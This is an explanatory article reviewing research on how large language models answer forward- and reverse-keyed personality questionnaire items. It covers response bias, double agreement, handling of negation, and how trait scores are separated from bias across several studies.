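# Reverse-keyed item inconsistency in language model personality questionnaires

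## What is a reverse-keyed item, and what counts as an inconsistent answer?

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, and respondents rate on a scale how well each one describes them. Psychologists developed these questionnaires for people, but researchers have recently also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and interpreted the scores as a description of the model's personality.

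Most questionnaires contain statements that describe opposite ends of the same trait. A talkative person should agree with "I talk a lot" and disagree with "I keep in the background". Language models often agree with both. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree with statements of both introversion and extraversion. A trait score based on such answers may reflect little more than a tendency to agree.

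### The Big Five and the agreement scale

Most of this research uses the Big Five, psychologists' most widely used grouping of personality traits. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, describe the traits roughly as follows. Extraverted people are outgoing and energetic, agreeable people are kind and compassionate, and conscientious people are organised and disciplined. People high in openness to experience are imaginative and willing to try new things. Emotionally stable people are less prone to anxiety and other negative emotions. Many authors score this last trait in the opposite direction and call it neuroticism.

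Statements often come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 items that went online in 1998. Its sample questionnaire has fifty items, ten for each trait, with answers from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") through 3 ("Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate"). Other questionnaires label the same five steps from "disagree" to "agree". Here, a 4 or 5 counts as agreement under either set of labels. IPIP items have no subject ("Am the life of the party"), and researchers who give them to models usually add "I".

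### Putting the questionnaire to a model

The model receives the questionnaire as text. Sühr and colleagues began each prompt with a standing instruction to reply with a single letter or number, followed by the questionnaire's own instruction, one statement, the list of possible answers and the word "Answer:". They took the next token, the smallest unit of text the model produces, as the response. If it matched none of the listed answers, they entered a 3, so a refusal and a neutral answer look the same in their data. The statements are the same ones people get. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), for instance, models rate "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and, a few lines later, "I see myself as someone who is reserved".

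Researchers can present each item in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation in which the model has no access to its other answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models in their main personality test. Researchers can also run the whole questionnaire as one conversation, in which each new item follows all the earlier items and the model's answers to them. This is closer to how a person fills in a paper questionnaire. A contradiction within a single conversation looks like a worse failure than one between fresh contexts, because the earlier answer is in the text when the model produces the conflicting one.

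Many researchers also try to give a model a trait. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) distinguishes prompting, which describes the desired character in words, from training and from activation steering, which alters the model's internal state as it runs. Trait fine-tuning, a form of training, takes a finished model and trains it further on examples of a high or low level of some trait. This changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training, so the trait should appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

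The training examples vary a great deal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 per trait, half showing a high level of the trait and half a low one. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models directly on questionnaires. Each example paired a statement with the reply that the model "strongly agrees" or "strongly disagrees" with it, and 36 statements were enough to raise scores for Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others. This method trains the model on the format of the test as well as, perhaps, the trait. Partly for this reason, researchers test on questionnaires not used in training, as Lulla and colleagues and Cho and colleagues did.

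### Keying and recoding

A forward-keyed item is a statement that a person high in the trait should agree with, such as "I start conversations" for extraversion. A reverse-keyed item is one that such a person should disagree with, such as "I keep in the background". The keying depends on which end of the trait the scale is named after. For example, "I get stressed out easily" is reverse-keyed in the IPIP questionnaire, which measures emotional stability, but would be forward-keyed on a neuroticism scale.

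Before the answers are averaged, a higher number has to mean more of the trait on every item. The IPIP scoring rule keeps answers to forward-keyed items unchanged and reverses answers to reverse-keyed items, so that 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4 and 3 stays the same. This is called recoding, and on a five-point scale it means subtracting the answer from 6. The table shows the recoding for one pair of extraversion statements.

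| "I talk a lot" | "I keep in the background" | Second answer after recoding | Extraversion score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The top row shows a consistent extravert and the second row a consistent introvert. The other three respondents all have an average score of 3, but only one of them chose the middle of the scale. Another agreed with every item, and the third disagreed with them all. A reader who sees only the trait score would think all three were people of ordinary sociability.

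The fourth row, 5 and 5, shows double agreement, which means agreeing with both a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item for the same trait. Researchers have to look for it in the raw answers, before recoding and averaging them.

A respondent who gives the same answer to every item gets a neutral score only on a balanced scale, one with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In the IPIP questionnaire, only the extraversion scale is balanced. Emotional stability has two forward-keyed items and eight reverse-keyed ones, while intellect and imagination, the IPIP's counterpart of openness, has seven and three. If a respondent marks 5 for all fifty items, the averages after recoding are 3.0 for extraversion, 3.4 for both agreeableness and conscientiousness, 3.8 for imagination and 1.8 for emotional stability. These scores describe a fairly inventive and very anxious person, but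 the differences between them come entirely from each scale's mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

### Why test makers include them, and what they cost

Reverse-keyed items exist largely because people, too, have habits of answering. A response bias is a tendency to favor one end of the answer scale regardless of the item's content, and acquiescence, or yes-saying, is a bias toward agreement. Rensis Likert, for whom this type of scale is named, proposed in 1932 that half the items should refer to the opposite pole, which makes it possible to tell a yes-sayer from someone who actually agrees. The review *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025) adds that forward-keyed items alone cannot always separate low scorers from average ones. Someone who rejects "I am the life of the party", for example, may be an introvert or merely average. Balancing the two kinds of item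 also lets researchers estimate each person's acquiescence and remove it from the scores. In *True or False?*, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds in 12,987 Brazilian schoolchildren. Scales made only of reverse-keyed items predicted language and mathematics results almost twice as well as scales made only of forward-keyed ones. Acquiescence seems to explain most of the gap, since correcting for it brought the figures closer together.

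Mixing forward- and reverse-keyed items somewhat lowers reliability and makes a questionnaire harder to read. Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018), in *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, gave 374 people three versions of a 20-item test of self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own abilities. Reliability, here a measure of how closely answers to the different items agree (at best 1), was .932 with all items forward-keyed, .921 with all of them reverse-keyed and .879 with a mixture. Average scores also differed between versions, but the differences disappeared once the researchers allowed for verbal comprehension, which suggests that reading skill was partly responsible. People also don't answer opposite items in exactly opposite ways. In the same study, 38% totally agreed that they were able to organise their own work, while 48.2% totally disagreed that they were incapable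 of it. The fair standard for a language model is therefore the modest inconsistency of human respondents rather than perfect symmetry.

### Contradiction and looser tension

A test maker can reverse a statement by adding "not" or a similar word, which makes a negated item, or by stating the opposite without a negation, which makes an antonym item. The IPIP extraversion scale has both kinds. "I don't talk a lot" and "I don't like to draw attention to myself" are negated items, and "I keep in the background", "I have little to say" and "I am quiet around strangers" are antonym items. Primi and colleagues recommend antonyms because negations may be harder to understand. But an antonym can change the meaning. Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues ask whether "I am not a good person" means the same as "I am a bad person", and the two can clearly differ.

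A negation does not by itself make an item reverse-keyed. For example, "I don't mind being the center of attention" is forward-keyed for extraversion. To test whether a model responds to the meaning of a statement or to single words in it, researchers need to distinguish keying from negation.

How serious a double agreement is depends on how the two statements oppose each other. The strictest case is a statement and its exact negation, such as "I talk a lot" and "I don't talk a lot", because exactly one of them must be true. "A lot" is vague, so a person near the borderline might hesitate over both, but anyone who marks 5 for each has given two answers that cannot both be right.

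Many opposites are weaker than that, and the 2025 review explains why with a distinction from logic. "Alive" and "dead" are contradictories, which means exactly one of them applies to an animal. "Small" and "large" are contraries, which means nothing is both at once, but many things are neither. It is therefore logical to reject both members of a contrary pair, but not to accept both. For example, the IPIP includes "I seldom feel blue" and "I often feel blue", and someone who feels blue now and then can truthfully reject both.

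Even this holds only if the two statements lie on the same scale of meaning, and questionnaire items often do not. "I talk a lot" is about quantity of speech, while "I keep in the background" is about a person's place in a group. Someone who talks constantly to close friends but stays at the edge of every meeting could accurately agree with both. "I don't like to draw attention to myself" and "I don't mind being the center of attention" barely conflict, since many people never seek attention but don't mind getting it. Yet these items have opposite keys, so agreeing with both counts as double agreement. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* argues that an answer can be inconsistent with the statistical model behind a test without being logically inconsistent, and that researchers have often mistaken the first kind of inconsistency for the second. People in the middle of a trait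 are especially likely to give such answers.

Agreement with both items in a pair is therefore weak evidence when the items are only loosely opposed. The evidence is stronger if a respondent does this on many pairs across several traits, because special cases can't easily explain them all. When one item exactly negates the other, agreement with both needs much less corroboration.

Many of the statements make no sense for a language model, which, as Li and colleagues point out, does not attend parties. This is a problem for the trait score, since there may be no true answer for it to capture. It is less of a problem for the consistency check, which can be done without knowing the true answer. A model with no social life could reasonably reject both "I talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "I am quiet around strangers", but having no social life is not a reason to accept both.

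Ready-made questionnaires contain few strict pairs, in which one item is the exact negation of another. The fifty-item IPIP questionnaire has none. Its closest pair is "I have a vivid imagination" and "I do not have a good imagination", which use different adjectives. It includes "I don't talk a lot" but not "I talk a lot", so a researcher who wants a strict contradiction has to add the second item.

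## How is the contradiction measured, and how large is it?

The main studies compare a model's average agreement with the forward-keyed items for a trait to its average agreement with the reverse-keyed items. They use averages because counting how often a model agrees with both statements in a pair would require someone to decide which statements form a pair, and ready-made questionnaires contain few clean pairs.

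### Separating trait from bias

Call these averages Rf and Rr. Both come from the raw answers on a 1 to 5 scale, before any recoding. Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as the midpoint of the scale plus a push from the trait, a push from response bias and some random noise. The trait pushes answers to forward-keyed items one way and answers to reverse-keyed items the other way. The bias pushes both the same way. Write T for the respondent's trait level, on the same 1 to 5 scale, and B for the bias in scale points. With enough items the noise roughly averages out, which leaves two equations:

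Rf = T + B

Rr = 6 − T + B

Subtracting the second from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

T = 3 + (Rf − Rr)/2

B = (Rf + Rr)/2 − 3

Suppose one model averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 1.5 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 4.5 and its bias is 0. A second model also averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed items, but 3.5 on the reverse-keyed ones, so its trait estimate is 3.5 and its bias is +1. The two models would look equally extraverted on the forward-keyed items alone.

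Because the averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items must both stay between 1 and 5, a large bias limits how far the trait estimate can move from 3. A model that answers 5 to every item has a bias of +2 and a trait estimate of 3, but that estimate contains no information about the trait.

B is nonzero whenever the two halves of a scale fail to mirror each other, which can happen without yes-saying or its opposite. For example, a chatbot that rejected opposite statements about sociability because it has no social life would get a negative B. This is one reason to compare models with people who answered the same items, although the comparison is imperfect in this case because people do have social lives.

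Sühr and colleagues use a measure they call agree bias. They recode the reverse-keyed items and subtract their average from the forward-keyed average. Recoding turns Rr into 6 − Rr, so agree bias equals Rf + Rr − 6, or 2B. An agree bias of 1.5 therefore means the average answer is 0.75 points too high.

An ordinary trait score mixes trait and bias. After recoding, the forward-keyed items average T + B and the reverse-keyed items average T − B. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

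(1 − p)(T + B) + p(T − B) = T + (1 − 2p)B

For a model that always answers 5, with T = 3 and B = 2, this comes to 5 − 4p. The result is 5 on a scale without reverse-keyed items and, as shown earlier, 1.8 on the IPIP's emotional stability scale, where p is 0.8. The bias cancels only when p is 0.5.

### Early evidence from three models

Sühr and colleagues gave the fifty-item IPIP questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The average agree bias was close to zero in people, 0.6 in GPT-4, and about 1.5 in both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Fewer than one person in 200 had a bias as extreme as that of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

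Pooling all five traits weakens the measure because they contribute unequally to the two kinds of item. Under the IPIP's keying, emotional stability supplies eight of the 24 reverse-keyed items but only two of the 26 forward-keyed ones. An unbiased respondent with a trait level of 3 for emotional stability and 4 for the other traits would therefore get an agree bias of about 0.26. Such an uneven profile could account for a good part of GPT-4's figure, but not for a figure of 1.5. Computing the bias separately for each trait avoids the problem.

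In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues had the models answer the BFI-2, a newer Big Five inventory with sixty items, as 100 different personas. Each persona was a few short statements such as "I practice yoga daily". The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers vary together across respondents. In human data, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for a trait fall into the same group with opposite signs, because people who agree with one kind tend to reject the other. GPT-4 showed this pattern only to a limited degree, and the other two models didn't show it at all when each item came in a fresh context.

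Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, was high despite this contradiction. It averaged between .85 and .94 for Llama 2 and between .90 and .92 for GPT-4, depending on the context, compared with .87 for humans. Sühr and colleagues argue that the language models' alphas are meaningless because the statistical model of personality that justifies using alpha fits their answers badly.

### Why a positive correlation signals bias

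Three models are too few to show why scores differ between models. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, treated each as a single respondent, and looked at how Rf and Rr vary together.

On a plot with Rf on one axis and Rr on the other, each respondent is a point. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the points slope downward, because extraverts are high on Rf and low on Rr and introverts are the opposite. If respondents differ mainly in their habits of answering, the points slope upward, because yes-sayers are high on both averages and naysayers are low on both.

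If trait (T) and bias (B) are independent, the covariance of T + B with 6 − T + B is the variance of B minus the variance of T. A positive correlation between the two averages therefore means that respondents differ more in bias than in trait, and a negative one means the reverse. If the correlation is r, bias accounts for a share of (1 + r)/2 of these differences. Random noise in the answers pulls r toward zero and the share toward 50%, which makes people and models look more alike than they are.

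The questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five inventory in which between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Each model received every item in a fresh context and gave its most likely answer. The human data came from 20,993 people. The table shows the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | 20,993 people |
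|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

The signs are opposite on every trait. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. The estimates are fairly rough with 56 models, but the lowest bound of any 95% confidence interval is still +.42.

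Five models each gave the same number for all 300 items. Most are very small, though one has 30 billion parameters. Their answers are pure response bias, and including them strengthens the correlation. Without them, it ranges from +.55 to +.74, which still implies a bias share of roughly 78–87%.

The percentages describe only differences between models. If every model had the same bias, say +1, it would shift all the points equally and add nothing to the correlation. The correlation can therefore miss a large bias that all models share. It can also make a small bias look important if the models hardly differ in anything else.

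### Reliability that depends on the keying

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 measures of risk preference, a mix of questionnaires and choice tasks that 1,507 people had previously completed. Choice tasks have their own version of keying. In a choice between two lotteries, for example, the riskier option can be A in one problem and B in the next, so a respondent who likes risk will switch letters and can be distinguished from one who favors B.

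Together with the five personality scales, this made 29 instruments, whose share of reverse-keyed items ranged from none to half. The more reverse-keyed items an instrument had, the less consistent its items were with one another after recoding. This relationship was almost perfect in the models (r = −.95) and much weaker in people (r = −.41). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items in the model data was .61 and alpha was .85 to .96, values a test maker would normally take as proof of an excellent scale. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −.52.

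This happens because recoding changes the sign of the bias on reverse-keyed items. The bias therefore raises the correlation between items with the same keying and lowers it between items with opposite keying. Averaged over all pairs in a long scale, it adds about (1 − 2p)² times its variance to the covariance between items, where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. If all items are forward-keyed, the whole bias counts toward apparent reliability. On a balanced scale almost none of it does, and only the trait can make the items consistent with each other. Alpha can even turn negative, because a balanced scale has slightly more pairs with opposite keying than with the same keying (25 versus 20 for ten items).

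Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern across ten conditions, which varied whether the prompt included earlier items, how the researchers extracted the model's answer, and the order of the answer options. The correlation between keying and apparent reliability stayed between −.83 and −.95, and was nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

High reliability on a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire is thus poor evidence that a model has a trait. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models the BFI-44, an older Big Five inventory, and found an alpha of only .167 for extraversion. Alpha rose to .932 without the reverse-keyed items, and the paper uses this forward-keyed version in its later analyses. But a scale with only forward-keyed items measures trait plus response bias (T + B),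 so the increase may be largely due to response bias.

### Profiles that depend on the items

If a model's bias is large, a researcher can change its measured personality profile by choosing different items. Forward-keyed items alone give a score of T + B, and reverse-keyed items alone give T − B. A model with a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of +0.6 would score 3.8 on the forward-keyed half of an extraversion scale and 2.6 on the reverse-keyed half, so it would look like an extravert on one half and an introvert on the other. If the model has the same bias on every trait, a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items will inflate all its trait scores, including those for traits that seldom go together in people.

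Meyer and colleagues made this comparison on 14 instruments that have items of both kinds. The average size of the bias across instruments, ignoring its direction, was 0.09 for the average person and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across the models. It was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). The researchers suggest that training data may contain more material about personality tests than about risk questionnaires.

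The human figure of 0.09 makes people look somewhat more consistent than a typical individual is. It is an average over the whole sample, so one person's tendency to agree with items cancels another's tendency to disagree, whereas each model is measured individually. The finding about the models doesn't depend on this comparison. Even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves gave noticeably different profiles.

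### Do the assistants simply resemble each other?

Developers train chat assistants toward much the same helpful, calm and polite character. If the assistants end up with nearly the same trait levels, almost any response bias will outweigh the differences between them, even if each assistant has a stable profile. The bias share would then be high because the models are alike, whether or not they are unusually inconsistent.

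Suppose, as a made-up example, that agreeableness has a standard deviation of 0.6 among people and only 0.1 among assistants, and that response bias has a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups. Bias then accounts for 15% of the differences between people and 86% of the differences between assistants. Both numbers fall within the ranges that Meyer and colleagues found. Yet the assistants are no more biased than the people, and a balanced scale would measure each of them correctly. The same objection applies to the reliability results, since alpha also depends on how much the respondents differ.

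The estimates of T and B for each model offer a better test, because they don't depend on how much the models differ from one another. If a shared character explained the result, the models' trait estimates should cluster well away from the midpoint, for instance at high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues found that they clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. The biases varied widely, with some models leaning toward agreement and others toward disagreement. So a shared character doesn't explain the result for the panel as a whole, since most of the models' answers showed little sign of any trait.

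But the panel consists mostly of open-weight models, many of them small, and the objection may be stronger for the assistants people commonly use. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on seven questionnaires. The models shared a profile of high scores on kindness and self-control and low scores on dominance and harmful intent. The uneven keying of one questionnaire, the fifty-item IPIP, allows a rough check of whether a lean toward agreement or disagreement could explain the scores. A model that agreed with everything would score high on imagination (3.8) and low on emotional stability (1.8), while one that disagreed with everything would show the reverse (2.2 and 4.2). The nine models averaged above the midpoint on both scales,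 which neither lean could produce alone. Their answers must therefore partly reflect a shared response to what the items mean, whatever its source.

Shao and colleagues could also recognise each model from its answers in repeated runs. But a response bias can be just as stable as a personality, so this is weaker evidence for a personality than it may seem. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias stayed about the same in direction and size across similar instruments.

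Better evidence of real differences between models comes from a task with far more items. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had models rate words on 14 qualities, such as pleasantness and morality. They separated the ratings into what all models agree on, a general lean toward high or low ratings, and each model's own pattern of reactions to particular words. The last part made up between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variance, depending on the quality. Models therefore differ in ways that a response bias can't explain, though a distinctive way of rating words is quite different from a trait such as extraversion.

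Refusals complicate all these estimates. In the study by Shao and colleagues, 13% of items never received a valid answer, including about 25% of extraversion items and 27% of emotional stability items. Sühr and colleagues would have entered a 3 for such items, which tends to pull a model's bias toward zero. Meyer and colleagues used software that forced the open-weight models to pick one of the listed answers, even when they would otherwise have declined. It is unclear how much those forced answers depend on the statement.

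### Larger and proprietary models

Model size accounted for only about 2–6% of the variation in bias among the 46 open-weight models that Meyer and colleagues tested, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The correlation between size and the amount of bias ranged from −.14 to −.25 across traits, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

The proprietary models' bias averaged 0.23 across the 14 instruments with both forward- and reverse-keyed items, about half the open-weight models' average of 0.48. On the personality questionnaire, the proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness. It was roughly twice the human level for openness and extraversion, and between those levels for neuroticism.

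Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average answers of all the people, a stricter standard by which both groups of models were more biased than humans. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes random slips in individual answers, and models that always give their most likely answer don't make such slips. But averaging also removes real differences in how people use the scale. The median person seems the more natural reference point for judging whether a model is less consistent than a person.

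Meyer and colleagues tested only ten proprietary models: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini model and Grok 4.2. They gave them the personality questionnaire on April 15, 2026 and the risk instruments on May 27. Ten models are too few to estimate the bias share in this group reliably. The correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages was still positive, but weaker than among the open-weight models. Bias varied so much from model to model that these results are a poor guide to later releases, which need their own tests.

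### Other measurements from 2026

The study by Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers in March 2026, and each model answered every item thirty times. On extraversion, the forward-keyed items averaged 3.89 and the reverse-keyed items 3.26. The 3.26 is presumably a recoded figure, because the study's scoring rule recodes reverse-keyed answers before averaging them. The raw average would then be 2.74, which gives a trait level of about 3.6 and a bias of about +0.3, the same as GPT-4's bias in the study by Sühr and colleagues. On average, the models agreed with the extraverted statements and were close to neutral on the introverted ones, which is a milder inconsistency than agreeing with both.

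The other traits were more internally consistent, with alphas from .631 for agreeableness to .797 for neuroticism. Several of these scales are close to balanced. On the BFI-44, four of the nine conscientiousness items are reverse-keyed, so response bias alone would produce an alpha near zero, but the actual alpha was .715. Models in this panel seem to have differed in how they responded to the content of the conscientiousness items, and not only in how readily they agreed. The results may differ from those of Meyer and colleagues because Contreras included many recent, large models. Averaging over thirty runs probably also raised the alphas by removing noise.

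Studies that assign personas find much more consistent answers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports average alphas of .79 to .86 on the BFI-44 when 11 models answered as various personas, about the same as in people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) provides a larger set of measurements, from a test of whether models can stand in for human survey respondents. In that study, 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, received the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The models answered a survey about work on each employee's behalf, and 13 of its 68 items are reverse-keyed.

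Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a negative correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in all 31 models that they tested repeatedly, with an average of −.52. Meyer and colleagues found strongly positive correlations, but they compared models with one another, each in its default state, whereas Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the employees that a single model was imitating. The profiles in the prompt described employees who differed in the trait, and any bias that the model applied equally to all of them did not affect the correlation. Each model also received all 68 items at once, so it could keep its answers consistent. The negative correlations therefore show that models can answer the two kinds of item in opposite directions when a prompt gives them a reason to, but not that the models have little bias of their own.

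To measure the tendency to agree, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used an index that, like B, averages the raw answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items. They expressed it relative to a human sample of employees, in units of the standard deviation between people. On average, the models were 0.24 standard deviations more inclined to agree than the employees, a small difference. Individual models ranged widely, from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite, with GPT-5.4 at +0.89 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at +0.09. Telling six of the models to answer like a real, varied respondent did not reduce this tendency, and their average rose from +0.21 to +0.33.

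The average may be small partly because the models avoided the ends of the scale and chose the midpoint more often than people did. Answers near the midpoint leave less room for either bias or the trait to show.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's later paper, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), revises the scoring of the August results so that the models' answers to reverse-keyed items are also reversed before being compared with the reversed human answers. The new scoring changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion that model answers can't replace human survey data.

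## Why would a model agree with both a statement and its opposite?

A model might agree with both statements because it tends to agree with whatever it is shown, misses the word "not", or tends to give flattering answers. It may also agree with both because each question is asked separately, or because the statements are not true opposites and agreeing with both is sensible. Some of these causes would lead to different answers to the four statements below, which use a trait word and its antonym, each with and without a negation.

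| Respondent | "I am talkative" | "I am not talkative" | "I am quiet" | "I am not quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent extravert | agree | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Yes-sayer | agree | agree | agree | agree |
| Naysayer | disagree | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| Extravert who misses "not" | agree | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Person in the middle | disagree | agree | disagree | agree |

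A respondent who gives flattering answers and considers talkativeness flattering would give the same answers as the consistent extravert. We can't predict any particular row from the fact that the questions are asked separately.

### A lean toward one end of the scale

A response bias could favor the word "agree", high numbers, or options in a particular place in the list. A bias toward agreement leads a model to agree with both a statement and its opposite, while a bias toward disagreement leads it to reject both.

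Attributing double agreement to a high bias estimate B can easily become circular. B is estimated from the same answers that contain the contradiction, so it may only give the contradiction another name. The explanation is more informative if the same bias appears on other items, as it does across similar instruments. Meyer and colleagues found the bias less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks, so it seems to depend partly on the answer format, and not only on a general tendency to agree.

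Some of the 56 models leaned toward disagreement instead, so they tended to reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy, the tendency of chat assistants to tell users what they want to hear, because sycophancy should push every model toward agreement. That argument works against a push that all models share, but less well against training in general, since different developers' methods could push models in different directions. The study included only models that had already gone through assistant training, so it can't show whether they leaned either way before that training.

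Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for yes-saying outside personality questionnaires and concluded that models lean toward the word "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version of each question offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the first label was correct. When the English question asked for agreement, the models said "no" 29% to 187% more often than they had chosen the second label in the neutral version. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

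The answers to the questions about disagreement fit this conclusion poorly. In those questions, "no" means the first label is correct, and all five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first label in the neutral version. Braun instead compared these answers with the count for the second label, which made "no" look more frequent than expected for four of the five models.

Comparing the agree and disagree versions directly avoids having to choose a baseline. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two for each text, so its "yes" answers should total 3,394, the number of English texts. In Braun's data, the totals are between 4,076 and 4,414 for the four open-weight models and 3,335 for GPT-4o. Each of the four must therefore have said "yes" to both versions for at least 20% to 30% of the texts, depending on the model, even though the models looked inclined to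 say "no" when the comparison was with the neutral question.

The two comparisons can give conflicting results because a "yes" is a particular word, has a position in the list of options, and affirms whatever the question asked. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these factors in ten frontier models using questions about moral dilemmas. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Huang also varied the order of "yes" and "no", and in some versions replaced both words with the labels A and B.

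The results differed sharply between models. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning turned off had a lean of −0.91, a strong pull away from "yes" when "yes" came first. Most of this (−0.70) was a pull toward the word "no", and the rest (−0.21) was a pull toward the option listed last. When the labels were A and B, it had almost no preference for affirming or denying. GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had hardly any lean on yes/no questions, but with the labels A and B it had a pull of +0.42 toward whichever option affirmed the question. That pull favors affirming both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", so it can produce double agreement even without the word "yes".

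Huang tested 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting and found at least one measurable lean of this kind in each. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models lean strongly toward answering "yes" and others toward "no".

A five-point scale also mixes the effects of an answer's position and label, along with the effect of its number. Meyer and colleagues found the same reliability pattern after reversing the answer options on every item, so the lean isn't specific to one layout, but that result doesn't show what causes it. They suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which could separate a preference for a position or label from the trait, but they have not yet tried this.

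### Missed negations

A model might also respond to the main words of a statement and miss the "not", treating "I don't talk a lot" much like "I talk a lot". A model with an extraverted profile would then agree with both statements, and one with an introverted profile would reject both. If so, the errors should be concentrated in negated items rather than in antonym items such as "I keep in the background".

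Older models had serious problems with reversed statements. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 693 questions from 39 psychological instruments. They first reworded any statement that already contained a negation. They then made two reversed versions of each statement, one by inserting a word such as "not" and one by rephrasing it without a negation. The models answered yes or no, and the researchers counted how often the answer flipped between a statement and its reversal, as it should.

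Ten of the 15 models scored close to or below the 50% expected from random answers. The five that did better were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two FLAN-T5 models and one BLOOMZ model. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and most of the open-weight ones were small even then.

Even for those models, missed negations are not the obvious explanation, because all 15 did worse on the rephrased statements than on those with an inserted "not". If the negation word had been the main obstacle, the rephrased versions should have been easier. Shu and colleagues suggest that "not" is a clear cue to flip the answer, while a rephrased opposite requires a deeper understanding of the sentence. Rephrasing can also change the meaning slightly, so some unflipped answers may have been reasonable.

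The score also can't distinguish a missed "not" from a response bias. A model that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer, so it scores zero on both kinds of reversal even if it has no particular weakness in negation. Shu and colleagues point to one small model, BLOOMZ-1B1, that seemed to answer this way.

When ten of the models were given a character, even the sentence "You are a normal person" lowered the average consistency under negation. But consistency rose in several cases where the character matched the questionnaire, such as when a model given an extraverted description answered questions about extraversion.

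Negation remains difficult for much newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They tested eight models on facts, logical reasoning and images. When the models answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

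Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of the negation inside four open-weight models. A "not" shifts the model's internal state in a similar direction whatever the question is about. The shift weakens retrieval of the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthens a favored alternative of the same type ("Paris"). In one model, cancelling the shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The negation fails when this suppression is too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer.

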